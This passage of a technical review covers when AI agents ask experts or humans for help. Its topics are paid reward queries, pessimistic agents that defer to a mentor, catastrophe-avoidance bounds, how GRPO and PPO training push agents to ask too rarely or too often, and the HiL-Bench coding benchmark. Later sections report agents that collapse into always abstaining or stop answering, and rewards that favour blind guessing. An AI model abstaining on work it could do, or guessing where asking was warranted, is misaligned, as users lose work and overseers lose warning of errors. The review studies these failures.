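If the algorithm picks each of four experts with probability 1/4 and then asks with probability 0.2, it obtains one in 20 of the possible readings and gives each a weight of 20. The weights keep the estimated losses correct on average, although the algorithm asks about some images more often than others. DeSalvo and colleagues prove that the algorithm is very unlikely to discard the best candidate.

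In experiments, the algorithm matched the accuracy of ordinary training with less than 40% of the expert queries. When there are many experts, much of this reduction comes from asking at most one per image. If some candidate rule fits perfectly, the expected number of queries grows only with the square root of the number of images, or more slowly under a sharper analysis. The proof assumes that at least one expert is right on every image. The analysis also counts every expert error as 1, so nothing leads the algorithm to use more of its queries on high-stakes cases.

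### Paying to see a reward

In active reinforcement learning, where the agent sees a reward only if it pays, its decisions affect both what it earns and what it can learn. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write its total return over *T* steps as

return = Σ (reward at step t − c · i_t)

where *i*_t is 1 if the agent pays at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't. Schulze and Evans describe a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors charge £5,000 to assess each additional patient. After 200 patients, the treatments look almost equally good. Whether to assess another depends on how many people will later receive the treatment, which standard methods for choosing between treatments do not weigh against the £5,000.

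Two small problems show which rewards are worth buying when the agent knows where each action leads but not what reward it gives. In "Late Fork", the agent has one available action in every state except the last, where it has two. A clinic faces this problem if every patient has the same three tests and then receives one of two drugs. The agent should pay only to see the results of the drugs, because it can't avoid the tests whatever their rewards. At a query cost of 0.5, buying the rewards for all three tests and the drug would cost 2 per patient, of which 1.5 would be wasted on the tests.

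In "Early Fork", the choice comes first and each option leads down a separate path, so every reward along the paths matters to the choice. For example, the clinic might have to choose between two four-stage treatments, one that earns 0.5 at its first stage and nothing afterwards, and one that earns 0.2 at each stage. An agent that bought only the first reward on each path would choose the treatment worth 0.5 in total over the one worth 0.8.

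### Why the usual ways of exploring fail

Reinforcement learning has several standard ways of making an agent try unfamiliar actions, but Schulze and Evans point out that they can leave the agent never paying to see a reward:

- Optimism adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and then plans as if the inflated rewards were known. An agent that knows its rewards has no reason to pay to see them.
- Thompson sampling draws one possible set of rewards from the agent's beliefs and plans as if it were the truth, so it fails for the same reason.
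- Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each action from experience. Taking an action and paying to see the reward always earns *c* less than taking the same action without paying, so the agent learns not to pay.

Calculating the value of one more observation does not solve the problem either. Suppose a hospital knows that its standard drug helps 60% of patients. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a new drug helps 80% of them and a 70% chance that it helps only 40%, so the new drug's expected success rate is 52%. One observed success would raise that rate to 58.5%, still below 60%. No single observation can change the choice of drug, so the calculated value of one query is zero.

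Two successes in a row would raise the average to 65%. This happens about 30% of the time, and the switch then gains an average of 0.053 per later patient, counting a success as 1. Over 1,000 later patients, being willing to ask twice gains about 16 on average, for at most 2 in query costs if each query costs 1. A hospital that looks only one query ahead misses this gain. Krueger and colleagues give the same reason for greedy strategies stopping their queries too early.

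### Rules of thumb and their results

Exact solutions are impractical for all but the smallest problems, so Krueger and colleagues proposed rules of thumb. For a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, their "mind-changing cost heuristic" estimates the number of queries, *m*, that it would take for the second-best option to look as good as the best. The agent pays for another observation only if

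c · m < α · (expected loss from settling on the current best option now)

where α is a setting that the designer chooses. With α = 1, *c* = 2 and *m* = 10, the agent asks if settling now would lose more than 20 over the remaining rounds.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance held up better when the cost changed. Some alternatives didn't account for the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result.

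For problems with several states, another of their rules sets the number of times to query an action at

N = k · (remaining episodes) · (value of knowing the reward) / c

where *k* controls how readily the agent asks, an episode is one run through the problem, and the value is per episode. With *k* = 1, 100 episodes left, a value of 0.05 and a query cost of 0.5, the agent queries the action 10 times. In Late Fork, the value of knowing an unavoidable reward is zero, so the rule correctly buys none of them.

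This rule did well on a problem like Late Fork. On a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it earned more reward than a method that chose *N* by simulation, but its query costs were so high that it did worse overall. It also made relatively few queries in the early episodes, when information would have been most useful. When the query cost was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain, partly because the task was hard and the agent's initial beliefs were optimistic. The experiments were small, and Krueger and colleagues call the work preliminary.

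Having to pay to see rewards makes learning harder, even for the best possible algorithm. Regret is the total amount by which an agent falls short of one that always picks the best option and never pays. In the worst case, the lowest achievable regret over *n* rounds grows as *n*^(2/3), compared with *n*^(1/2) when rewards are free to see. For 10,000 rounds these are about 464 and 100, leaving out constant factors. The higher rate comes from options that are almost equally good. In an ordinary bandit, trying the slightly worse option adds little regret, but here each observation adds its cost *c*, however close the options are.

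Later work reached similar rates. Ji and colleagues credit Tucker and colleagues (2023) with proving an upper limit of the same order for bandits with costly rewards. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) covers a version, first studied by Seldin and colleagues, in which the learner can also pay to see the results of options it did not choose. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends that version to decisions that depend on context, such as a patient's symptoms. If someone else knows what an unchosen option would have done, the learner can discover that it is harmful without causing the harm.

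### Errors that nobody sees

An agent that asks for help too rarely may never discover that it should ask more. Suppose the hospital's model estimates that it misreads 0.5% of children's X-rays, but the true rate is 30%. With a query cost of 0.05 and a perfect radiologist, it asks only if its estimated error rate is above 5%. It therefore decides every child's image itself and never sees the correct answer, so its estimate stays at 0.5%. Over 10,000 X-rays, including 1,000 of children, it misreads 300 of the children's images.

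The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the model estimated its error rate at 30% when it was actually 0.5%, it would ask about every image. Comparing its readings with the radiologist's would soon show that it rarely needed help. Learning from answers thus reduces over-querying but may not reduce under-querying.

Schulze and Evans found a similar "vicious circle" in an agent's planning. They adapted BAMCP, an existing algorithm that chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. It completes each simulation with a simple learner trained only on the rewards the agent has actually bought. If the agent has bought few, this learner acts almost at random, even after a simulated query has revealed the better option. The query then appears to have a cost but no benefit, so the agent doesn't buy the reward and the learner doesn't improve.

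They tested this with two options that succeed 20% and 80% of the time and a query cost of 0.5. Over 30 rounds, always picking the better option earns 9 more than picking at random, while three queries cost 1.5. An optimal agent would certainly ask in the first few rounds, but BAMCP almost never did. Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the learner train on simulated rewards and runs several simulations before judging a query. It was close to optimal with more than 15 rounds. With 12, it still failed to ask when it should have, because over so few rounds a query is worth its cost only if the agent makes no mistakes afterwards.

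Random audits can break the circle by having the expert check a small share of the cases the system would have decided alone. The model decides 8,000 of the 10,000 X-rays alone. Auditing 2% of these takes 160 queries and costs 8. About 20 of the audited images are of children, and the model will have misread about 6 of them, far more than a 0.5% error rate would produce. Asking about all 1,000 children's images would cost 50 and prevent 300 errors, for a net saving of 250.

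The audit has to report results separately for children, because the error rate across all 8,000 images is 4.6%, just below the 5% limit. How much weight the audit gets relative to the model's earlier estimate also matters. If the system counts that estimate as 200 checked images with one error, an audit that finds 6 errors in 20 images raises it only to 3.2%. The system would start asking only after a second such audit.

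Uniform audits are slow to find errors on rare, severe cases. In the earlier example with 10 severe cases in every 1,000, a 2% audit checks an average of one severe case per 5,000 cases. If the error rate on severe cases is 3%, the audit would find its first such error after about 170,000 cases, on average. A designer should therefore audit high-stakes cases much more often than routine ones.

Optimism can also break the circle if it concerns what a query might reveal. Schulze and Evans adapted the mind-changing heuristic so that the agent compares its current policy with the best one still consistent with the evidence. This makes an action worth querying if it might turn out very well. On 25 random problems, the agent queried far too often unless it was tuned, and even after tuning its average return was 48.5, compared with 55.7 for simply querying each action the first *N* times and 60.2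 for BAMCP++. The simple rule did better than BAMCP++ on the fork problems with 50 episodes, which had too many possible futures for BAMCP++ to simulate well.

A third remedy is to make the agent pessimistic about outcomes it hasn't seen. If it assumes that an unfamiliar action may turn out badly, it has more reason to ask than to act alone. This works only if the agent recognises what is unfamiliar, so it would not make a model that is 99.5% confident about children's X-rays any more inclined to ask.

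### When a mistake cannot be undone

Audits and paid rewards reveal mistakes after they happen, which is too late if a mistake is irreversible. Sometimes a human can still repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied robots that get stuck in states they cannot leave without assistance, such as after pushing an object off a table. Their agent learns to detect and avoid such states and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer human interventions than earlier methods. This approach does not help when a human cannot undo the damage, as in a car crash.

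*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Exploration can't help, because the first choice is permanent. The agent needs an expert, called a mentor in this literature, to choose the action before it acts.

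Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

Suppose a delivery robot has a usual route, worth 0.6, and a shortcut whose value it doesn't know.

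| Model of the world | Probability | Usual route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut is clear | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut is blocked | 26% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Shortcut destroys the robot | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

On average the shortcut is worth 0.656, so an ordinary agent would take it. The pessimistic agent considers the first two models, which cover 96% of its belief. The shortcut is worth only 0.1 in the worse of these, so the agent keeps to its usual route. The possibility that the shortcut destroys the robot has no effect at the 95% setting, so a designer worried about dangers this unlikely would have to choose a higher setting.

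An agent this cautious would never learn on its own that the shortcut was clear, so it sometimes defers to the expert. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the expert's behavior, according to their probabilities. It defers if the value of following that expert in that world exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. If it samples the world where the shortcut is clear and an expert who takes it, the expert's value is 0.3 higher than the agent's worst-case value. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent then defers with probability 15%. It therefore keeps asking occasionally as long as it thinks the expert might do much better.

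Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the expert and that its probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a given class before the expert does. Designers need not list the disasters they fear, as long as the class includes them. But the class will include good events too, so the agent would also avoid making a harmless improvement before the expert does.

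The proofs assume that the true world and the expert's true behaviour are among the models the agent considers, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an idealisation because its calculations are intractable in general. The results about performance and asking hold in the limit of unlimited time, so a designer can't use them to estimate how many queries to expect in the first year.

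### Limits on both harm and queries

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces beliefs about whole worlds with a measure of how similar two situations are. It defines an agent's success as its probability of avoiding catastrophe at every step, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual steps. A low average risk is not enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

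They first prove that, in general, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the expert never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the safe action in another, and each wrong action has a small risk of causing catastrophe. With 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, the queries cover at most a tenth of the sections, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on half of them. If a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

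Two assumptions rule out such cases. One is that the expert's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn from examples. The other, called local generalisation, is that an action the expert would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. In symbols, for situations *x* and *x*′,

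| safety in x of the expert's action for x − safety in x of the expert's action for x′ | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where *L* is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. Without some assumption like this, a single departure from the expert's choice could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding catastrophe can then be impossible even when the expert's behaviour is learnable.

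At each step, their 2025 algorithm predicts the expert's action from earlier answers, then checks whether the expert has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the expert and follows the answer. It also asks at random in familiar situations to test its predictions. The predictions keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

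Random queries alone would save effort but allow more mistakes. Suppose a learner that saw the expert's choice at every step would make at most 10 mistakes. If it asks at random on 1% of steps, the limit on its expected mistakes rises to 1,000. Without the similarity check, any of those mistakes could be catastrophic.

Plaut and colleagues prove that three quantities shrink towards zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows: the share of steps on which the agent asks, its additional risk of catastrophe compared with the expert, and its average shortfall in reward. The reward comparison runs the expert and the agent separately from the same start, so an agent that enters "Hell" is not excused for doing its best once there. Leaving out constants and logarithms, all three limits shrink as

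T^(−1/(2n+2))

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, this factor is 3% for one dimension, 32% for five and 93% for 100. With ten dimensions, reducing it to 10% would take 10²² steps. For anything as complicated as an X-ray, the theory therefore shows that the agent can eventually become self-sufficient, but it promises almost no saving in queries within a realistic time. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded expert decisions could improve the limits considerably.

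The limits also compare the agent only with its expert, so they offer little protection if the expert is careless. The algorithm needs to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. No existing method can do this. If the algorithm treated a child's X-ray as similar to an adult's, it would apply the adult answer without asking. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

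Plaut and colleagues' theory also sets no query cost. It limits harm and queries separately. They note that one could combine the two into a single objective, but that it is unclear how to choose the trade-off.

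## How reinforcement learning changes the rate of asking

A developer who trains a language-model agent with reinforcement learning can account for both harm and queries in a single objective, such as a reward for the finished task minus a penalty for each question. The best policy under this objective asks whenever the expected gain in task reward exceeds the penalty. But training reaches a policy through many small updates, each based on a few sampled attempts, and these updates can push the rate of asking close to zero or one when neither is optimal.

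### Learning from groups of attempts

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text. In policy-gradient training, the agent attempts a task and receives a reward. The update then makes the actions in that attempt more likely if the reward was better than usual, and less likely if it was worse. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, describe the update as an average over rollouts of

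(reward − baseline) × (the parameter change that makes the rollout's actions more likely)

The baseline estimates what the agent normally earns on the task, and the reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model to predict the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each rollout with the average of its whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

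advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a coding agent attempts a task four times, with a reward of 1 for a working program and a deduction of 0.1 for each question. In two attempts it asks one question and succeeds, for a reward of 0.9 each. In the other two it guesses what the user wanted, and receives 1 for the correct guess and 0 for the wrong one. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the advantages are 0.49 for each attempt that asked, 0.74 for the correct guess and −1.72 for the wrong one. The advantages of the two guesses sum to −0.98, so the update favours asking, although the correct guess gets more credit than either attempt that asked.

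### A certain cost and a rare harm

Every question the agent asks incurs a penalty, but the harm that a question prevents may be rare. Suppose that if the agent doesn't ask, 1 episode in 1,000 ends in harm with a penalty of 100. Asking always prevents the harm and incurs a penalty of 0.05. The average penalty for not asking is then 0.1 per episode, twice the penalty for asking.

If a training batch contains 500 episodes with a question and 500 without, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that no harm occurs in the episodes without one. In those batches, the average reward is 0.05 higher for episodes without a question, so the update makes questions less likely. In the other 39% of batches, episodes without a question lose at least 0.2 each on average, and the update makes questions more likely.

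Updates towards asking less are more frequent, but this alone does not bias plain policy-gradient training, because the updates towards asking more are larger and outweigh them. The imbalance does make training noisy, and a run may drift a long way towards asking less before the first harm occurs. Limiting the size of updates can turn this noise into a bias. If every batch moved the policy by the same distance, 61% of the moves would be towards asking less.

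PPO and GRPO use clipping, which limits how far one batch can change an action's probability. Bereket and Leskovec found that clipping caused no bias in their experiments, but those experiments did not involve a rare harm. The risk described here is therefore based on arithmetic rather than an observed failure.

### What dividing by the standard deviation removes

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can remove information about the size of the query cost. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, and four of them asked one question each. The rewards are 1 and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the query cost, so the mean is 1 − *c*/2 and the standard deviation is *c*/2. The advantages are −1 for asking and +1 for not asking, whether *c* is 0.001 or 0.5.

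If the task is dangerous and the four silent rollouts each lose 100, the advantages become +1 for asking and −1 for silence, an update of the same size as before. These results follow from GRPO's formula. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, the division always keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

The loss of size does no harm if the agent can tell safe tasks from dangerous ones, because it can learn to ask only about the dangerous ones. If it cannot tell them apart and there are 999 safe tasks for each dangerous one, 999 groups push it towards not asking for every one that pushes it equally hard towards asking. The division then replaces the optimal rule with a majority vote, so the agent learns to ask only if asking is better in more than half of the cases it cannot tell apart.

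The same happens when harm occurs by chance within a group. The table uses the costs from the previous example, with four of eight rollouts asking. The "push towards asking" is the sum of those four rollouts' advantages.

| What happens in the group | How often | Push without the division | Push with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 99.6% | −0.1 | −4.0 |
| One silent rollout causes harm | 0.4% | +49.9 | +1.5 |
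| Average over all groups | | +0.1 | −4.0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation moves training towards not asking, although asking is the better policy here and training would move towards it without the division. Real groups often also contain both successes and failures, as in the coding example. The standard deviation then depends on those outcomes too, so the query cost keeps some of its relative size.

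Several variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, drop the division. Bereket and Leskovec tested this change on models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, a model trained with standard GRPO predicted 99%, the highest available probability, for every category where "yes" was more likely than "no", and 1%, the lowest, for the rest. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either case.

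Their explanation also fits the table. The division gives less weight to outcomes whose rewards vary widely within a group, such as the rare harm. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents without the division, includes a similar proof that dividing shifts the target of training unless rewards vary equally for every outcome.

None of these models could ask for help, so the experiments do not measure under-querying. But a model that predicts 99% when the true figure is 70% would ask too rarely, like the overconfident models described earlier.

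Dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause other problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with separate rewards for a correct call and for the correct format. The model used the correct format 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO, but never when trained without the division. It did so 81% of the time when each reward was normalised separately. Normalising a query cost separately would again erase its size, so the designer would have to restore it with a weight.

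### Questions that never get tried

Policy-gradient training can reinforce only what the agent does in its rollouts. If an agent asks in 1 rollout in 1,000, a group of five rollouts includes a question only 0.5% of the time. In the other groups, training compares only unaided attempts, so the agent gets no evidence about what a question would have achieved. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) point out in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that even a reward for useful questions provides no signal when a rollout contains none.

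An agent that always asks can get stuck in a similar way. If every rollout in a group asks exactly one question, the query cost lowers all their rewards equally and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so even a high cost doesn't train the agent to ask less.

GRPO also gives every piece of text in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent asks a good question and then makes an arithmetic mistake, training discourages the question along with the mistake.

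One remedy is to teach the agent to ask before reinforcement learning begins. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for AgentAsk, a module that checks messages between AI agents and asks one of them a question if something seems wrong, so the expert is another AI agent, not a human. They first trained the module to imitate a stronger model's decisions about when, whom and what to ask. They then used reinforcement learning, because imitation does not teach the module when to stay silent or how to weigh accuracy against cost.

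One part of AgentAsk's reward is 1 for a question that resolves the problem, −1 for a question that leaves another one needed, and 0 for not asking. This part favours asking whenever a question has a more than 50% chance of resolving the problem, however little is at stake. A penalty for repeated questions and a reward for the system's final success partly counteract this.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a shopping assistant to identify which object a customer means. Its reward is 1 for the right object and -1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question it asks, and it can ask up to three. If two objects are equally likely, guessing earns 0 on average, while first asking a question that distinguishes them earns 0.9. But only 162 of the 11,082 real training episodes required three questions, so the assistant had few chances to learn from such cases.

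Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore added 18,600 artificial episodes to the initial training, in which the assistant imitates an ideal questioner. They note that imitation penalizes a needless question and a wrong answer equally, so the query cost does not affect what the assistant learns from it. Their method, BACE, then keeps the language model fixed and has it write both a question and an answer at every turn. Reinforcement learning trains a separate component to choose between them, which keeps trying both during training. BACE chose the optimal number of questions more consistently than GRPO.

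### Rewards that favour guessing

Many training rewards are 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Under such a reward, an agent that gives up earns nothing, so it does better to guess even with a 1% chance of being right. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, citing *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025).

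An agent that asks a question in the middle of a task can still earn the full reward afterwards, unlike one that gives up. But a 0-or-1 reward counts every failure equally. Like the earlier system that never asked about severe cases, an agent trained on this reward has no more reason to ask when failure would destroy valuable data than when it would only leave the task unfinished.

Arora and colleagues studied such a reward in Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares and loses on hitting a mine. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a reward only for completing the board. The model hit a mine in 17.0% of test games and made errors much more often late in the game, when a risky move could still win but a safe, incomplete board earned nothing. With a reward of 0.5 for avoiding mines without finishing, and an altered training objective, it hit a mine in 6.0% of games and completed 77.4% of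 boards, up from 67.4%.

### Training a silent model to ask

Li and colleagues tried to correct both the lack of clarifying questions and the lack of credit for asking them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about financial tables and reports from the PACIFIC dataset, in which 16% of the questions are ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model could think, ask the user a question, or answer. GPT-4o played the user and was told what the user meant, but was instructed not to reveal any figures.

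The CIGAsk paper first fine-tuned a model on about 1,300 conversations that included clarifying questions. This improved the model's answers, but it never asked a question in testing. The paper then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward based on how many words its final answer shared with the correct one. CIGAsk, the paper's method, adds two more rewards.

One is for how much a question helps. A frozen reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and again with the reply removed. The reward is

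0.3 × log( probability with the reply / probability without it )

with the logarithm limited to between −0.5 and 2. A reply that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.33. The reference model stays fixed because a model that scored its own questions would change the scoring as it learned. When Li and colleagues tried that, the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous queries.

The other reward is for asking at the right time. The agent gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and loses 0.3 for failing to. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear query, but gets nothing for answering one directly. If the agent thinks a query is ambiguous with probability π, this bonus favours asking when

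0.3π − 0.3(1 − π) > −0.3π

which simplifies to π > 1/3. The size of the bonus cancels out, so changing it alters only how much the bonus counts relative to the other rewards.

Li and colleagues trained the model with and without each addition. Answer scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Answer score | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
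| GRPO, answer reward only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the information reward | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The answer reward alone produced a few questions, so the fine-tuned model must have asked occasionally during training. The ambiguity bonus accounts for most of the rise in asking. The information reward does less to encourage questions, partly because Li and colleagues normalise it over the questions in each group. If a group contains only one question, its information reward equals the average, so it gets no credit however useful it was. The information reward did improve the answers that followed a question. Without the bonus, the model also failed more often when it tried to ask, for example by writing the user's reply itself.

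CIGAsk's 26% rate of asking on clear queries is substantial because most queries are clear. If 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, as in the whole dataset, about 61% of the queries it asked about were clear. Compared with using the answer reward alone, CIGAsk asked about 31 more queries per 100 and raised the total answer score by 11.2 points per 100 queries. Assuming one question per query, the extra questions would be worthwhile if each cost less than about 0.36 of a fully correct answer. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, the same method asked about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, so the rewards do not always lead to over-querying.

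Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so small differences are hard to interpret. The share of ambiguous queries that the model asked about was 68% with a bonus of 0.1, 87% with 0.3 and 79% with 0.5. The fall at 0.5 could be a real effect or chance.

The quality of the simulated user also affected the rate of asking. When a weaker model, Qwen2.5-3B, played the user, the trained agent asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous queries. Only one of the eight replies checked from this simulated user matched what the user was supposed to mean. Asking less is sensible if real users answer just as badly, but an agent trained this way would ask too rarely with users who answer well.

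The ambiguity bonus also requires someone to label every training query as ambiguous or clear. It gives every ambiguous query the same weight, so it doesn't encourage the model to ask more readily about a figure that a large payment depends on.

### When giving up takes over

Arora and colleagues studied agents with a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know", undoing their changes or handing the task to another model. The agent gets 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount in between for falling back. They call this amount *c*, but it is written here as *f* to avoid confusion with a query cost. It is a reward, so a higher value makes falling back more attractive. Falling back is optimal when the chance of success is below *f*, which is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 1 − *f*.

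The first experiment trained a small network to solve mazes. A clear passage always led to a safe square, but reaching the goal required solving the maze within 50 steps. Every maze was solvable. With *f* = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO converged within a few dozen updates to a policy that always went to the safe square.

With RLOO, the result depended heavily on the fallback reward. At 0.1, the agent stopped falling back and made many errors. At 0.2, it continued to solve some mazes but soon stopped improving. At every tested value of 0.3 or higher, it always fell back. The agent's initial success rate was about 20%, so a fallback reward of 0.4 was worth about twice as much as an average attempt. Falling back was therefore reasonable for an unskilled agent, but it prevented the agent from learning to solve mazes well enough to make attempts worthwhile.

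Arora and colleagues prove that such a policy is hard to leave. When one outcome has probability *p*, the size of the expected update is at most

G × (1 − p)

where *G* is a constant. If the agent falls back 99.9% of the time, the update is at most a thousandth of *G*, even if trying harder would eventually pay off. The same limit applies to an agent whose attempts almost all end in errors. The proof covers the plain expected reward and not GRPO's version with the division, although GRPO collapsed in the maze too. Adding a bonus for varied actions did not help.

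A language model, Qwen3-1.7B, collapsed in the same way when trained using RLOO with *f* = 0.4, abstaining on every mathematics problem. A repaired method solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58%, for an average reward of 0.44. Always abstaining earns 0.40, only slightly less, with no correct answers.

The repair, called GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − f) · log(probability of success) + f · log(1 − probability of error)

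The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the agent to attempt the task. Suppose 64 rollouts contain one success and 63 fallbacks, with *f* = 0.4. Ordinary training gives the success 2.5 times the reward of a fallback. GracefulRL gives it 97 times the weight of a fallback if we leave out the small smoothing constant that Arora and colleagues add.

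They trained Qwen3-4B with five values of *f* at once, each paired with an instruction about how cautious to be. On AIME mathematics competition problems, the error rate fell from 79.1% with *f* = 0 to 8.9% with *f* = 0.8, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have declined at least 73% of the problems at *f* = 0.8. This is a good trade unless handing over a problem is worth less than about 4% as much as solving it.

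The repaired objective also has a different optimum from expected reward. Suppose the agent's attempts at a task succeed with probability *p*, which is below *f*. Expected reward is highest if the agent never attempts the task, but the repaired objective is highest if it does so in a share (1 − *f*)/(1 − *p*) of rollouts. With *f* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5, that share is 40%, and half of those attempts will be errors. This calculation ignores the smoothing constant and assumes many rollouts, but it suggests that the repair, which keeps the agent from falling back too often, makes it fall back too seldom on some tasks.

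GracefulRL can still collapse. In the maze with *f* = 0.8, it always fell back when training used 16 or 32 rollouts per update, but it kept some successes with 64. Arora and colleagues did not test the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

Another experiment kept ordinary RLOO but set the fallback reward to a fraction of the model's current success rate, so it could never exceed what an average attempt earned. This led to the opposite collapse on mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B's fallback rate rose to about 30%, then dropped below 0.5% after roughly 850 updates, and the model ended with errors on about 57% of its training rollouts.

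### Search agents that stop answering

An agent may also stop deciding cases when its reward gives it no reason to decide them. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. They used PPO and a reward for word overlap with the correct answer. Several times during training, the overall score dropped sharply because the model had stopped giving answers, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable.

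A missing answer and a wrong answer both earned 0, while a guess had some chance of being right, so the reward should have encouraged guessing. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was avoiding the effort of complex reasoning, but the reward did not penalize effort. The collapse therefore looks like a failure of the training process, and it shows that the reward alone does not determine which way an agent will err.

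Subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a missing answer and 0.1 for failing to search stopped the collapse, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. The penalty for a missing answer also makes a wrong answer score better than no answer. This encourages the agent to guess even when it has no idea, so the penalty would be the wrong correction if wrong answers did real damage.

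The choice of training method also changed how often the agents searched, although searches carried no penalty. On simple questions, Qwen2.5-7B searched 1.96 times per question after PPO and 1.02 times after REINFORCE, an older method that Xu and colleagues used without a baseline. Both versions answered 52.0% correctly. If each search had been a question to a human expert, PPO would have given the expert almost twice as much work as REINFORCE with no gain in accuracy.

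## How often current language-model agents ask

Most of the agents in these training experiments were small research models. For large commercial models, the most detailed evidence comes from HiL-Bench, Scale AI's set of incomplete coding tasks described earlier. It tests only requests for information. Asking permission before a risky action is a different skill, and fewer studies have measured it.

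### Tasks that cannot be finished without asking

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent repairs real software, and half from BIRD, where it turns questions into database queries. Annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, three to five in each. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill by guessing, such as a standard port number. They kept a task only if reference models almost never passed it without help and at least one model usually passed it once every gap was filled.

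The agent asks questions through a tool, ask_human. The "human" is a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. The tool rejects very broad questions and never fills more than one gap per question. A real colleague might answer a broad question with several useful facts, so some agents may do better with people than they do here.

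The main score is the harmonic mean described earlier, called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

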